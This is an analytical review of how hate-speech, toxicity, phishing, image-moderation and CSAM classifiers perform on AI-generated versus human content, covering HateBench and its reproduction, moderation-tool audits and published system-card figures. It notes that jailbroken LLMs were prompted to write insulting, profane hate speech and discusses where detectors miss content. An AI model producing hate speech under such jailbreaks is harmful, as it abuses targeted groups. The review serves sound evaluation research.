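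The scatter is a more promising explanation. If hateful LLM responses are similar, a detector that recognizes one will recognize most of them. Other research supports the premise. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a paper on provenance detection, found that LLM texts lie closer to one another than human texts do. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) describes LLM-written toxic language as repetitive and less varied than what people write. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports that LLM-written cyberbullying conversations reproduce the broad structure of real ones but distort how participants behave and how the abuse develops. The explanation also requires the detectors' errors to fall mostly on the unusual texts, which none of this research establishes.

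The prompts probably made the LLM texts even more uniform. Each response answers one of six requests to say something about a named group, and it will often be plain praise or insult. Annotators' agreement was above 0.9 for four of the six LLMs, so most of those responses must have been easy to label. Agreement was lowest for OPT, at 0.61, and the detectors scored between 0.61 and 0.74 on its responses, close to their range on human comments. OPT's training data included a lot of Reddit posts, and its output resembles them. The OPT results suggest that messy, ambiguous text is hard for detectors whether a person or an LLM wrote it. GPT-4 is a partial counterexample, since its responses were easy for people to label but hard for most of the detectors.

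The labels differ too. Three specialists labeled the LLM text, while 11,143 crowd workers annotated MHS. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PersonaHate*, a paper on generating training data for hate-speech detectors, that MHS scores each comment on a continuous scale of severity. Researchers have to choose a cutoff to get yes-or-no labels from these scores. Comments just above and just below the cutoff get opposite labels although they are about equally severe, and a detector will get many of them wrong.

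Part of the gap could also come from a difference in how common hateful texts are in the two sets. They make up 46% of the LLM set. At the error rates in the table, Moderation's macro-F1 would drop to 0.632 if only about 6% of the human comments were hateful, and Perspective's would drop to 0.679 if about 12% were. But both percentages can't be true of the same comments, and at 12% Moderation would still score about 0.72. Prevalence therefore can't fully explain both drops, though it may contribute to each.

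### Whether jailbreaks made the test easier

Jailbroken models wrote 3,301 of the 3,641 hateful responses (91%). Both jailbreaks include instructions to use at least two swear words in every sentence and to insult the user. The resulting hate speech may therefore be unusually explicit and easy to catch.

But jailbreaks also put swear words into harmless text, which makes false alarms more likely. Profanity appears in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful responses. In one, GPT-4 uses very crude language to praise women's ability to multitask. The annotators labeled it non-hateful, but Moderation flagged it.

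The scores suggest that the second effect was at least as strong. Moderation seems to have been less accurate on jailbroken responses than on ordinary ones, even though its macro-F1 was slightly higher (0.814 versus 0.798). Only 14% of the ordinary responses were hateful, compared with 61% of the jailbroken ones. If Moderation had made errors at the same rates on both, this difference alone would have raised its score from about 0.74 to 0.86. Jailbreaks may have made the hateful responses easier to catch, but they probably didn't make the benchmark as a whole easier for Moderation.

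### Other human datasets

The size of the gap between detectors' scores on human and machine-written text, and sometimes its direction, depends on the human dataset used. Shen and colleagues ran their detectors on ten human datasets. OpenAI's Moderation scored 0.632 on MHS but 0.999 on HateCheck, a set of expert-written test sentences that they suspect OpenAI used in training. Detectors generally did best on the datasets they had trained on. Detoxify (Original), for example, scored about 0.90 on the training and validation parts of its Wikipedia data, 0.737 on the test part, and much lower on unfamiliar datasets.

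Zhang and colleagues compared four detectors on the HateBench texts and three datasets of human-written text. All four scored higher on HateBench than on MHS or HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. On the third human dataset, a collection of tweets called Davidson, two detectors scored higher than on HateBench: Cardiff-RoBERTa (0.908 on Davidson, 0.827 on HateBench) and LFTW (0.823 on Davidson, 0.794 on HateBench). Detoxify and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, scored higher on HateBench. Davidson dates from 2017 and many researchers have used it, so some of these detectors may have seen parts of it in training.

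Even on the same dataset, the two papers' scores can differ by nearly as much as the gap itself. Detoxify scores 0.718 on MHS in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but neither version of Detoxify scores above 0.595 in the original comparison. Different thresholds, severity cutoffs or ways of averaging F1 could explain the difference.

The detectors still do better on the LLM text in ten of the twelve comparisons in *PersonaHate*. These detectors seem to have no general difficulty with LLM-written hate speech of the fairly blunt kind in HateBench. It is much less clear how well they would do on LLM text that resembles ordinary online comments.

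### The 2026 reproduction

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study by running current versions of the detectors on the original texts and by generating a new dataset with the same prompts and jailbreaks. They added GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct to the original six LLMs, and also tested omni-Moderation, a newer version of OpenAI's service.

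The reproduction's results on the original texts are even closer to the first study's than they appear. Shen and colleagues reported macro-F1, but the reproduction's precision and recall figures show that its F1 is for the hateful class alone. The first column of scores in the table below converts the original results to hateful-class F1.

| Detector | F1 on LLM text, original study | F1 on LLM text, reproduction | F1 on human text, reproduction |
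|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| omni-Moderation | not tested | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| Perspective | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.549 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.593 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.581 |
| HSBERT | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.578 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.472 |

Detoxify (Unbiased) changed the most. Its recall rose from 0.760 to 0.917 while its false-positive rate stayed at about 0.30. A threshold change alone is unlikely to explain this, because lowering the threshold normally raises the false-positive rate along with recall. Becker and colleagues attribute the change to model updates.

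Every detector again scored lower on human text than on LLM text. Becker and colleagues describe their human-text scores as significantly worse than the original ones. Of the seven detectors both studies ran on human text, Perspective fell the most, from 0.679 to 0.484. LFTW fell by 0.11, but HSBERT and Detoxify (Unbiased) rose slightly. The switch from macro-F1 to F1 for the hateful class could explain much of the fall, because the latter is usually well below macro-F1 when hateful items are a minority. When 10% of items are hateful, the gap between the two measures can easily be about as large as Perspective's drop.

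The thresholds may have put human text at a further disadvantage. The original paper doesn't state its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues inferred them from the released data, then set their own by choosing the value that gave each detector its highest F1. They appear to have chosen these on the LLM texts and then applied them to the human comments. For TweetHate, LFTW and Detoxify, F1 hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds, so the choice should matter little if the same is true on human text. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain are very sensitive to the threshold.

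### An LLM as judge

Becker and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5-mini, label the 16,524 responses in the new dataset, and they checked its labeling against human labels. Its labels matched the original human labels on 86.4% of the HateBench texts, and new human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900 responses. On the HateBench texts, it labeled 748 non-hateful responses as hateful and 270 hateful responses as non-hateful.

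The judge was therefore no more accurate on the original texts than TweetHate, the best detector, which matched 86.6% of the human labels. Even a perfect detector would disagree with such a judge on roughly one text in eight, while a detector that shared the judge's mistakes would appear more accurate than it was. This may have happened with omni-Moderation, which had the highest F1 on the new dataset, at 0.891. Becker and colleagues suggest that it benefited because OpenAI made both the detector and the judge.

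The new dataset is also of little use for testing detectors on hate speech from recent LLMs. GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and the current version of GPT-4 produced no responses that the judge labeled hateful, even with the jailbreaks. For these models, the dataset can show whether a detector flags harmless text, but not whether it misses hate speech. Of the three added models, only Mistral-Instruct wrote hateful text, and it wrote more of it than any other model in the study.

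### False alarms on text about gay people

In the reproduction, every detector except BERT-HateXplain flagged many harmless texts about gay people as hateful, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues blame their new thresholds, since they did not see this problem in the original results.

The paper's error count for texts about gay people can't be right as it stands. The paper reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts and wrongly flagged 508, a total of 595. But the original dataset contains only 222 texts about gay people and the new one 314, which makes 536. The count may include texts about other groups.

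The original study has milder signs of the same weakness. Shen and colleagues replaced words one at a time to see which most influenced a detector's score, and "gay" ranked first for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. On the LLM texts, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for those about gay people to 0.933 for those about Christians.

Perspective scored 0.804 on human comments about gay people, well above its score on the LLM texts, which reverses the benchmark's main result for this group. It also did better on human text about lesbian and bisexual people, but worse on human text about straight people. An average over 34 groups hides these differences, and a platform that relied on it could remove harmless LLM-written posts about some groups far more often than it expected.

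### Toxicity classifiers

Toxicity is broader than hate speech and usually includes insults and abuse that don't target an identity group. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warned that Perspective was trained on forum comments, so the output of language models fell outside its training domain. They also pointed out that researchers often cut the output off after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which could cause scoring errors by leaving a fragment of a word that looked like a swear word. Automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer passages.

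A later dataset avoids one of the main weaknesses of the HateBench comparison, its use of different labelers. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, had six students relabel about 11,500 texts under a single set of instructions. The texts came from four datasets of human posts and from ToxiGen, a dataset written by GPT-3. ToxiGen's original labels were especially unreliable because any text generated from a toxic prompt was labeled toxic. On a test set that mixes both sources, Perspective classified only 50% of the texts correctly, compared with 79% for a RoBERTa model trained on the new labels. These scores don't show whether the GPT-3 texts were easier or harder to classify than the human ones. Even separate scores would not isolate the effect of authorship, because ToxiGen consists of statements about 13 minority groups while the human posts cover a wider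 range.

Detectors' scores can also drop sharply when people still write the text and only the setting changes. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had typed into a demo of the chatbot Vicuna, about 7% of them toxic. OpenAI's Moderation caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective only 2.7%. When they did flag a message, both were usually right, with precision of 84% and 91% respectively. People tend to give a chatbot questions and instructions, whereas the older training data consists mostly of social media remarks.

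Perspective failed largely because of its threshold. The 2.7% comes from the recommended threshold of 0.7. Lin and colleagues had also used Perspective as a first filter, and skipped labeling any message that scored below about 0.04. In a trial sample, this filter missed only one of 48 toxic messages and reduced the labeling by about 60%. Perspective therefore ranked most toxic messages above a large share of the harmless ones, but the researchers found no threshold that separated the two groups well.

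Lin and colleagues also trained RoBERTa separately on several datasets and tested each version on their chatbot messages. Training on Jigsaw, a set of human comments, gave an F1 of 0.284, and training on the GPT-3 texts in ToxiGen gave 0.305, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Training on ConvAbuse, which contains abuse that people direct at conversational AI systems, gave 0.516, and training on other ToxicChat messages gave 0.721. Training data from a similar setting thus helped much more than training data written by humans.

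*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from several chatbot platforms, reports that Detoxify and Moderation give substantially different toxicity rates for the same messages. Estimates of how often chatbots produce toxic replies therefore depend heavily on which classifier researchers use.

### Phishing and spam

Phishing messages try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and detectors mostly do worse on them when an LLM wrote the text. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM-written phishing, tested ten detectors without retraining them and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on LLM-written messages than on human-written ones, including the spam filters Rspamd, SpamScanner and SpamAssassin. SecureNet, the best on human-written messages,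 fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

The human and LLM messages came from different public datasets, and Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of LLM authorship from other differences between the datasets. They did find one plausible mechanism. In human writing, phishing messages use tactics such as appeals to authority or friendliness more than harmless messages do, but this difference largely disappears in LLM writing because LLMs make harmless messages more persuasive too. On one measure of friendliness, the median score was 0.70 higher in LLM phishing than in human phishing, and 0.81 higher in harmless LLM messages than in harmless human ones.

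This may help explain why phishing and hate speech give opposite results. HateBench's prompts asked for praise or abuse, which makes the two classes more distinct. A phishing message is supposed to look like a legitimate one, and an LLM that writes both in the same polished, friendly style makes them more alike. SecureNet did miss more of the phishing messages that scored high on friendliness, but two other detectors caught more of them.

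In a more controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages using three methods from earlier papers. Detection rates differed significantly between the methods, which shows that wording alone can change whether a message is detected. With the method that let an LLM rewrite most freely, the messages that detectors missed were much less likely to mention a login or an account than those they caught. The experiment only compares rewriting methods, so it doesn't measure the effect of moving from a human author to an LLM.

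One detector trained only on older phishing and harmless email did transfer well. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that it reached an F1 of 0.91 in a test with 333 LLM-written emails, each tailored to its target. Nahmias and colleagues built the detector by having several LLMs answer questions about the persuasion tactics in each email and training the classifier on the answers, so it depended less on exact wording. This result seems to conflict with the finding that persuasion no longer separates phishing from harmless messages in LLM text. Both can be true if people wrote the harmless emails in the test, because those emails would still differ from the phishing in persuasion. In that case, the detector might do considerably worse in an inbox where LLMs also write the ordinary email.

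## Audits of commercial moderation tools on newer image generators

Many companies use a hosted service or a free model instead of building their own harm classifier. An audit from October 2026 tested three such tools on generated images, mostly from newer generators than those behind UnsafeBench. Every tool missed a large share of the harmful images in most categories. Many of the misses seem to come from a high threshold or from kinds of harm that the tools don't cover in images. The audit included no harmful photographs, so it doesn't show whether the tools do worse on generated images than on real ones.

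### How the audit worked

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, used five open generators with their external safety filters switched off. Three were Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1-dev. The other two were AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, community versions of Stable Diffusion which their makers advertise as able to produce sexual images. The researchers sampled 1,500 images, 250 from ordinary news captions and 250 from prompts for each of five harms: sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate and harmful stereotypes.

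Eight people annotated the sample, and at least four rated each image. They rated each kind of harm as "no", "mild", "moderate" or "extreme". The researchers averaged the ratings and, in their main analysis, counted anything from "mild" upward as harmful. Agreement was high for sexual content, violence and self-harm (Fleiss' kappa between 0.80 and 0.85) and lower for hate (0.61) and stereotypes (0.62). All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, which probably matters most for the hate and stereotype ratings.

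The researchers tested provenance detectors, some of which did worse on explicit images. They also tested OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma 2, an open model from Google. They flagged an image when a tool's score for the harm reached 0.5. The last two columns of the table come from the paper's appendix, which counts "mild" images as safe.

| Harm | Tool | Precision | Recall | AUC | Recall, mild = safe | AUC, mild = safe |
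|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | OpenAI | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 | 44.4% | 0.95 |
| Sexual | Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 0.83 | 81.5% | 0.87 |
| Sexual | ShieldGemma 2 | 10.0% | 20.1% | 0.50 | 21.0% | 0.51 |
| Violence | OpenAI | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 | 78.3% | 0.96 |
| Violence | Rekognition | 93.7% | 63.4% | 0.81 | 72.6% | 0.85 |
| Violence | ShieldGemma 2 | 59.3% | 37.2% | 0.79 | 40.6% | 0.81 |
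| Self-harm | OpenAI | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| Self-harm | Rekognition | 17.5% | 64.9% | 0.71 | 65.6% | 0.71 |
| Self-harm | ShieldGemma 2 | 9.4% | 58.5% | 0.68 | 52.5% | 0.66 |
| Hate | OpenAI | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.49 | 1.9% | 0.49 |
| Hate | Rekognition | 100.0% | 6.8% | 0.53 | 13.2% | 0.57 |
| Hate | ShieldGemma 2 | 22.4% | 56.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.71 |
| Stereotypes | OpenAI | 5.2% | 8.2% | 0.47 | 2.7% | 0.45 |
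| Stereotypes | Rekognition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.49 | 0.0% | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes | ShieldGemma 2 | 9.9% | 31.7% | 0.46 | 30.1% | 0.46 |

### Low recall with a high AUC

OpenAI's tool caught only 30.4% of the sexual images, but its AUC was 0.92, far above chance. Most of the sexual images it missed must have scored below 0.5 but higher than most of the non-sexual images.

A lower threshold would therefore catch many more of them. The audit also gives the area under the precision-recall curve (precision averaged over all levels of recall), which is 0.77 for OpenAI on sexual images. Even if precision was perfect up to the current recall of 30%, it must average about 0.67 over the rest of the range. The same calculation for self-harm gives about 0.60. These figures apply to a test set in which 12% of the images are sexual and 6% show self-harm, and precision would be lower on a platform where both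 are rarer.

The scores may be low because OpenAI calibrated them to reflect the probability that an item violates its policies (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). An image that the annotators found suggestive, but that probably doesn't violate those policies, should get a low score. The scores also depend on the mix of images used for calibration. If 1% of those images were sexual, then by Bayes' theorem an image with a score of 0.1 would have about a 60% chance of being sexual in the audit, where sexual images are much more common. The 0.5 threshold would still leave it unflagged.

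"Mild" images account for part of the gap. The annotators' guidelines define them as images whose connection to the harm "requires interpretation", such as a person in a suggestive pose without any nudity. The published precision and recall imply that OpenAI's tool flagged about 57 images as sexual, including only about one of the roughly 60 mild ones. Recall rises to 44.4% when mild images count as safe, but more than half of the moderate and extreme images are still unflagged. Some of these may also fall outside OpenAI's rules, since the audit's "moderate" level includes partial nudity and OpenAI defines the category as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement".

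Company policies can be much narrower than researchers' labels. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google relabeled part of the UnsafeBench test set under its own policies. So few images still counted as violent or dangerous that Google used the false-positive rate instead of F1 as its main measure for those two categories.

A stricter definition explains less of the result for self-harm. OpenAI's category includes images that only depict self-harm, and the annotators rated about 40 images as extreme, meaning explicit and graphic. The tool flagged about 15 images for self-harm, so it missed at least about 25 of the extreme ones. Its scores separated self-harm images from others well (AUC 0.95), so the flagging threshold is the more likely cause.

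The audit scored each category separately, so a platform might still have blocked many of these images under another category. Across all images made from self-harm prompts, OpenAI's self-harm score flagged between 0.5% and 12.7%, depending on the generator, while its violence score flagged between 46% and 73%.

### AUC figures for the other two tools

Rekognition's AUC isn't comparable with OpenAI's. By default, according to AWS, the Amazon division that sells the service, Rekognition returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50%. If the researchers kept this setting, every image below the cutoff got the same score, and the AUC reflects little more than a yes-or-no decision. The AUC of such a decision is

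AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

This formula gives 0.83 for sexual images and 0.81 for violence, both matching the published figures. Rekognition may rank images better than its AUC suggests, but checking this would require its scores below 50%.

The audit probably also understates Rekognition's precision on self-harm. The published figures imply that Rekognition flagged about 350 images each for violence and self-harm, so the researchers may have used one broad violence label for both. In that case, most of the "false alarms" on self-harm were other violent images. AWS lists a separate label for self-injury, which might have done better.

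ShieldGemma 2's result is harder to explain. In the audit, the model separated sexual images from others no better than chance, whereas Google's team measured a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 89.7% on its own generated test images. Google's policy covers only explicit material, but the AUC stays at 0.51 even when mildly sexual images count as safe. A lack of generated images in training is an unlikely cause, because Google trained the model partly on such images, although they came from its own generator, Imagen. The audit may have run the model incorrectly for this category, though the model's AUC of 0.79 on violence suggests that the setup worked at least in part.

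### Whether the tools cover hate and stereotypes

For hate and stereotypes, most AUCs are close to 0.5, so changing the threshold wouldn't help. Giakoumoglou and colleagues call the result for stereotypes a fundamental failure to detect such content. But none of the three tools has a category for stereotypes, and only Rekognition has one for hateful images.

OpenAI's hate and harassment categories accept only text, and OpenAI warns that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in both. ShieldGemma 2 comes with policies for sexual, dangerous and violent content. Users can write other policies, but Google didn't fine-tune the model for them. For both tools, the researchers therefore used the highest score in any available category. This measure would give low scores to hateful pictures without blood or nudity and high scores to gory pictures with no hateful content, which explains why about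 96% of the images that OpenAI's tool flagged in the hate test were not hateful. ShieldGemma 2's better AUC of 0.64 may come from its policy on dangerous content, which covers the promotion of terrorism.

Under hate symbols, AWS lists only three labels for Rekognition (Nazi Party, White Supremacy and Extremist), while the annotators also counted hateful text and gestures. This narrower scope is consistent with Rekognition's perfect precision and very low recall. More than half of the images the annotators found hateful were only mildly so, but Rekognition also missed most of the extreme ones, since it flagged about 16 images in all and the annotators rated about 56 as extreme.

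An earlier study, *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested several moderation tools on 62 images that plainly displayed a slur or a hate symbol. OpenAI's moderation model flagged two of them. GPT-4o, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI built it, flagged all 62 when the researchers asked whether the images were hateful, so the underlying model could recognize content that the moderation tool didn't report. Microsoft's multimodal moderation service flagged only 22, even though it has a hate category. The study also found that moderation tools often miss hateful messages hidden in generated optical illusions.

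### Why the audit can't measure distribution shift

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the tools struggle because their developers trained them mainly on real images. They didn't test this explanation on comparable real photographs. If the threshold is the main problem, OpenAI's tool might also catch only 30% of sexual photographs. They used real news photographs to put their image-quality scores in context, but such photographs are mostly harmless, so running the tools on them would have measured little except false alarms.

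Comparing the five generators gives a little indirect evidence that an unrealistic look doesn't make Rekognition miss more violence. The annotators found violence in 74% to 98% of the images made from gore prompts, depending on the generator, and Rekognition flagged 56% to 77% of the images in the larger unannotated set. For each generator, the share that Rekognition flagged was between 73% and 79% of the share that people found violent. The annotators rated 30.9% of Flux.1-dev's harmful images as clearly realistic, but only 1.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. If an unrealistic look made Rekognition miss more violence, this ratio should have been lower for Stable Diffusion 3.5 than for Flux.1-dev, but it was slightly higher (78% against 73%). This doesn't rule out an effect of source, because generated images can differ from photographs in ways that people don't notice.

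OpenAI's tool shows much larger differences on sexual images. People found sexual content in 66% of the images that Flux.1-dev made from sexual prompts, more than for any other generator, but the tool flagged only 10.4%. For AbsoluteReality, the figures were 54% and 45.8%. Flux.1-dev's images may have been less explicit, in which case the tool was applying a stricter standard than people did for what counts as sexual, or the tool may be worse at recognizing sexual content from that generator. The audit doesn't break down severity by generator, so either is possible. Anyone who used the tool's flags to compare generators would have put Flux.1-dev roughly level with the two generators whose images people least often found sexual.

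### Agreement with people in a second study

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the March 2026 study, reports better results for OpenAI's tool. It compared classifiers to choose one for labeling images from seven generators, including five multimodal LLMs, which produce both text and images. The Moderation API matched human labels on 89.2% of a random sample of 400 images, well ahead of MultiHeaded and the Stable Diffusion filter. The human labels were fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.786 between the two annotators.

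High agreement doesn't imply high recall, though. In the October audit, OpenAI's tool missed 70% of the sexual images but still agreed with the annotators about sexual content on roughly 91% of all images, because most images weren't sexual and it almost never flagged those. A tool that flagged nothing would have agreed on 88%. The March study doesn't report recall or the share of unsafe images in its sample, so recall could be high or low despite the 89.2% agreement.

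Broken images may have inflated the agreement. On one set of complex prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pixels or pictures of text 80% of the time. The Moderation API classified 99.4% of all broken images from unsafe prompts as safe. If the sample of 400 contained many broken images, they would have raised the agreement without testing whether the tool recognizes harm.

The choice of classifier also affected which generator looked safer. On one set of short prompts, the Moderation API flagged 54.3% of the images from the multimodal LLM Janus and 27.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, after another filter had removed some images from both. On the unfiltered images, MultiHeaded flagged 39.0% for Janus and 41.0% for Stable Diffusion. Therefore, either at least one classifier made errors that depended on the generator, or the two classifiers used different definitions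 of harm that affected the generators differently.

### Error rates that developers publish

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the Moderation API's accuracy on text for each category but gives no figures for images. OpenAI has published more about the separate monitors that check the output of its own generators.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with prompts written to produce images that break the company's rules. In standard mode, the generator produced 3,112 images. An AI grader judged each image ten times and labeled 685 as violations by consensus. The image monitor caught 598 of these, a recall of 87.3%. Adding the check on prompts raised recall to 96.1%.

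In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons about a request before making an image, the monitor caught only 357 of 464 violations (76.9%), and the two checks together caught 87.5%. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so the remaining violations may have been harder to recognize. The difference isn't visible in the card's headline figure: about 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes, because thinking mode produced far fewer violations to begin with.

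These recall figures could be too high. If the grader and the monitor miss the same kinds of harmful images, the test counts those images as harmless. The card also gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how many acceptable images the monitor blocked to reach this recall.

For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports only the combined effect of its safeguards. With the main model, users would have seen a violating image for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. The safeguards blocked about 95% of the prompts that didn't end in a safe image, including 99% for sexual content and 97% for hate, but 78% for wrongdoing. OpenAI therefore does check generated images for hate in its own product, although the moderation tool it offers to other developers doesn't. The results for some categories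 rest on very few prompts. For example, the 2.56% rate for Images 2.0 in the extremism category would correspond to one image out of 39.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports both missed detections and false alarms for video. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the generator trained not to refuse, then tested the production safeguards on the resulting videos. The share of harmful videos caught (recall) ranged from 95.1% for violence to 99.7% for self-harm. The share of harmless videos wrongly blocked ranged from 0.9% in the extremism and hate test to 5.4% in the self-harm test.

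The self-harm result is almost the reverse of the Moderation API's in the October audit, where precision was 93.3% and recall 14.9%. If 1% of videos showed self-harm and the safeguards made errors at the published rates, only about 16 of every 100 blocked videos would show it. The false-alarm rate on ordinary videos may be lower, since people looking for weaknesses wrote the test prompts. The two tests used different media and labels, but the contrast still shows that two classifiers from one company can strike very different balances between missed harm and false alarms.

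## Child sexual abuse imagery and the limits on public testing

Researchers can lawfully collect images of violence or adult nudity to benchmark classifiers, but they can't collect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, creating or possessing CSAM has been illegal in the UK in all contexts, including safety testing. In practice, only a few authorized bodies can train or test classifiers on it. None of UnsafeBench's 11 categories deals specifically with child abuse, and no published results appear to compare a CSAM classifier's performance on real and AI-generated images.

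### Hash matching and classification

Most platforms look for CSAM by hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Police forces and hotlines keep lists of hashes for images that a person has already confirmed as abuse, and a platform compares each upload's hash with the list. A match means the upload is a copy or near copy of a known image, so no model has to judge what it shows. A classifier judges what an image shows, so it can flag one that isn't on any list, but it also makes mistakes.

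The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a tool for scanning phones at the UK border that takes about 15 seconds to check a phone against a police database of millions of known files. The tool doesn't detect new material because it only matches files already in the database.

A newly generated image is new material in this sense. Once analysts have found and hashed it, matching works as well on its copies as on copies of a photograph. Distribution shift therefore doesn't affect hash matching, but hash matching misses the growing share of images that aren't on any list. In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a podcast from early 2024, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory said generators were producing thousands of new images a day. One of the hosts, Alex Stamos, said the existing system assumed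 99% of the material in circulation was old.

If hash matching catches every known image and a classifier catches 70% of new ones, the two together miss 0.3% of the material when 1% of it is new and 15% when half of it is new. The classifier's recall on generated images therefore matters much more than it used to.

### What developers have published

In November 2024, Thorn, a US child-safety nonprofit, and Hive, a content-moderation company, released a classifier trained on real abuse images. It is meant to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that isn't on any hash list, and a human reviewer checks what it flags. Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, said in Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024) that extensive testing had substantially reduced false positives and false negatives, but he declined to share figures. He added that platforms wouldn't want a tool that was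 wrong in 99 out of 100 flags.

That bar is low. If one upload in 10,000 is CSAM and the classifier catches 90% of it, a false-positive rate just under 0.9% meets the bar, though only about 1% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless image in 11,000. At that rate, a test with as many harmless images as UnsafeBench, about 6,000, would more likely than not record no false alarms. Outsiders would need a very large test set to check whether the classifier raises more false alarms on, say, generated pictures of adults.

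Thorn has since promoted its classifier in *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025). Its article *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2025) describes generated images as increasingly hard to tell from photographs and as a burden on investigators, but gives no figures for how well Thorn's tools recognize them. Neither Thorn nor Hive appears to have published separate error rates for real and generated images, so outsiders can't check whether the classifier works equally well on both.

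*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024), a Polish study, shows what researchers can publish under these restrictions. It used images that internet users had reported to Dyżurnet, a public hotline. Only hotline staff could view the illegal ones. The researchers ran their models on an isolated server and saw only aggregated results, so they couldn't examine the illegal images to find out why a model had failed or whether a label was wrong.

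Their best model classified 90.17% of the images correctly, but it only had to decide whether an image was sexually explicit, regardless of the age of the people in it. About 64% of the test images were explicit, so labeling every image explicit would have achieved that accuracy. On the other hand, more than two-fifths of the non-explicit images contained nudity or mild erotica, which made them hard to classify. The results don't distinguish real from generated images.

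Gutfeter and colleagues propose a system in which a second model estimates age, and an image is flagged as CSAM if it is explicit and shows a minor. Researchers could legally test the first model on generated adult pornography and the second on generated ordinary pictures of children. But the combined recall would remain uncertain. If each model caught 90% of abuse images, the system could catch between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the same images both models missed. The legal images may also be a poor substitute for the illegal ones. When Gutfeter and colleagues first trained their model on adult pornography, its accuracy on the hotline's images fell, and they suggested that the two kinds of material might differ substantially.

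### Changes in realism and volume

The best public description of the generated images comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK nonprofit that finds CSAM online and gets it removed. The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reports that the first examples its analysts saw, in spring 2023, had obvious flaws such as mismatched backgrounds and badly proportioned bodies. Half a year later, even trained analysts struggled to tell some generated images from photographs. Thiel was more cautious a few months after that, reporting that police and child-safety groups had told him the share they couldn't distinguish was still fairly low, though growing. The two accounts are compatible, because the IWF's strongest statement concerns only the most convincing images.

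According to the factsheet, all the AI-generated imagery that the IWF assessed in 2025 looked significantly more realistic than before. This could make a classifier trained on photographs more accurate, since its inputs now look more like its training data, or it might make no difference if the classifier responds to details that people don't notice. Either way, test results from 2023 would be weak evidence of how well a classifier handles current images.

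The IWF also studied one dark-web forum in September 2023 and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted there within a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal, spending an average of about 28 seconds on each, and judged 2,978 (27%) to be criminal under UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to count as "pseudo-photographs", and the rest fell under a law on drawings and other non-photographic images. A classifier used on such a forum would have to separate the criminal images from a much larger number of others that presumably resemble them.

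More recent counts are higher. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, and the percentage increase in the factsheet implies about 13 in 2024.

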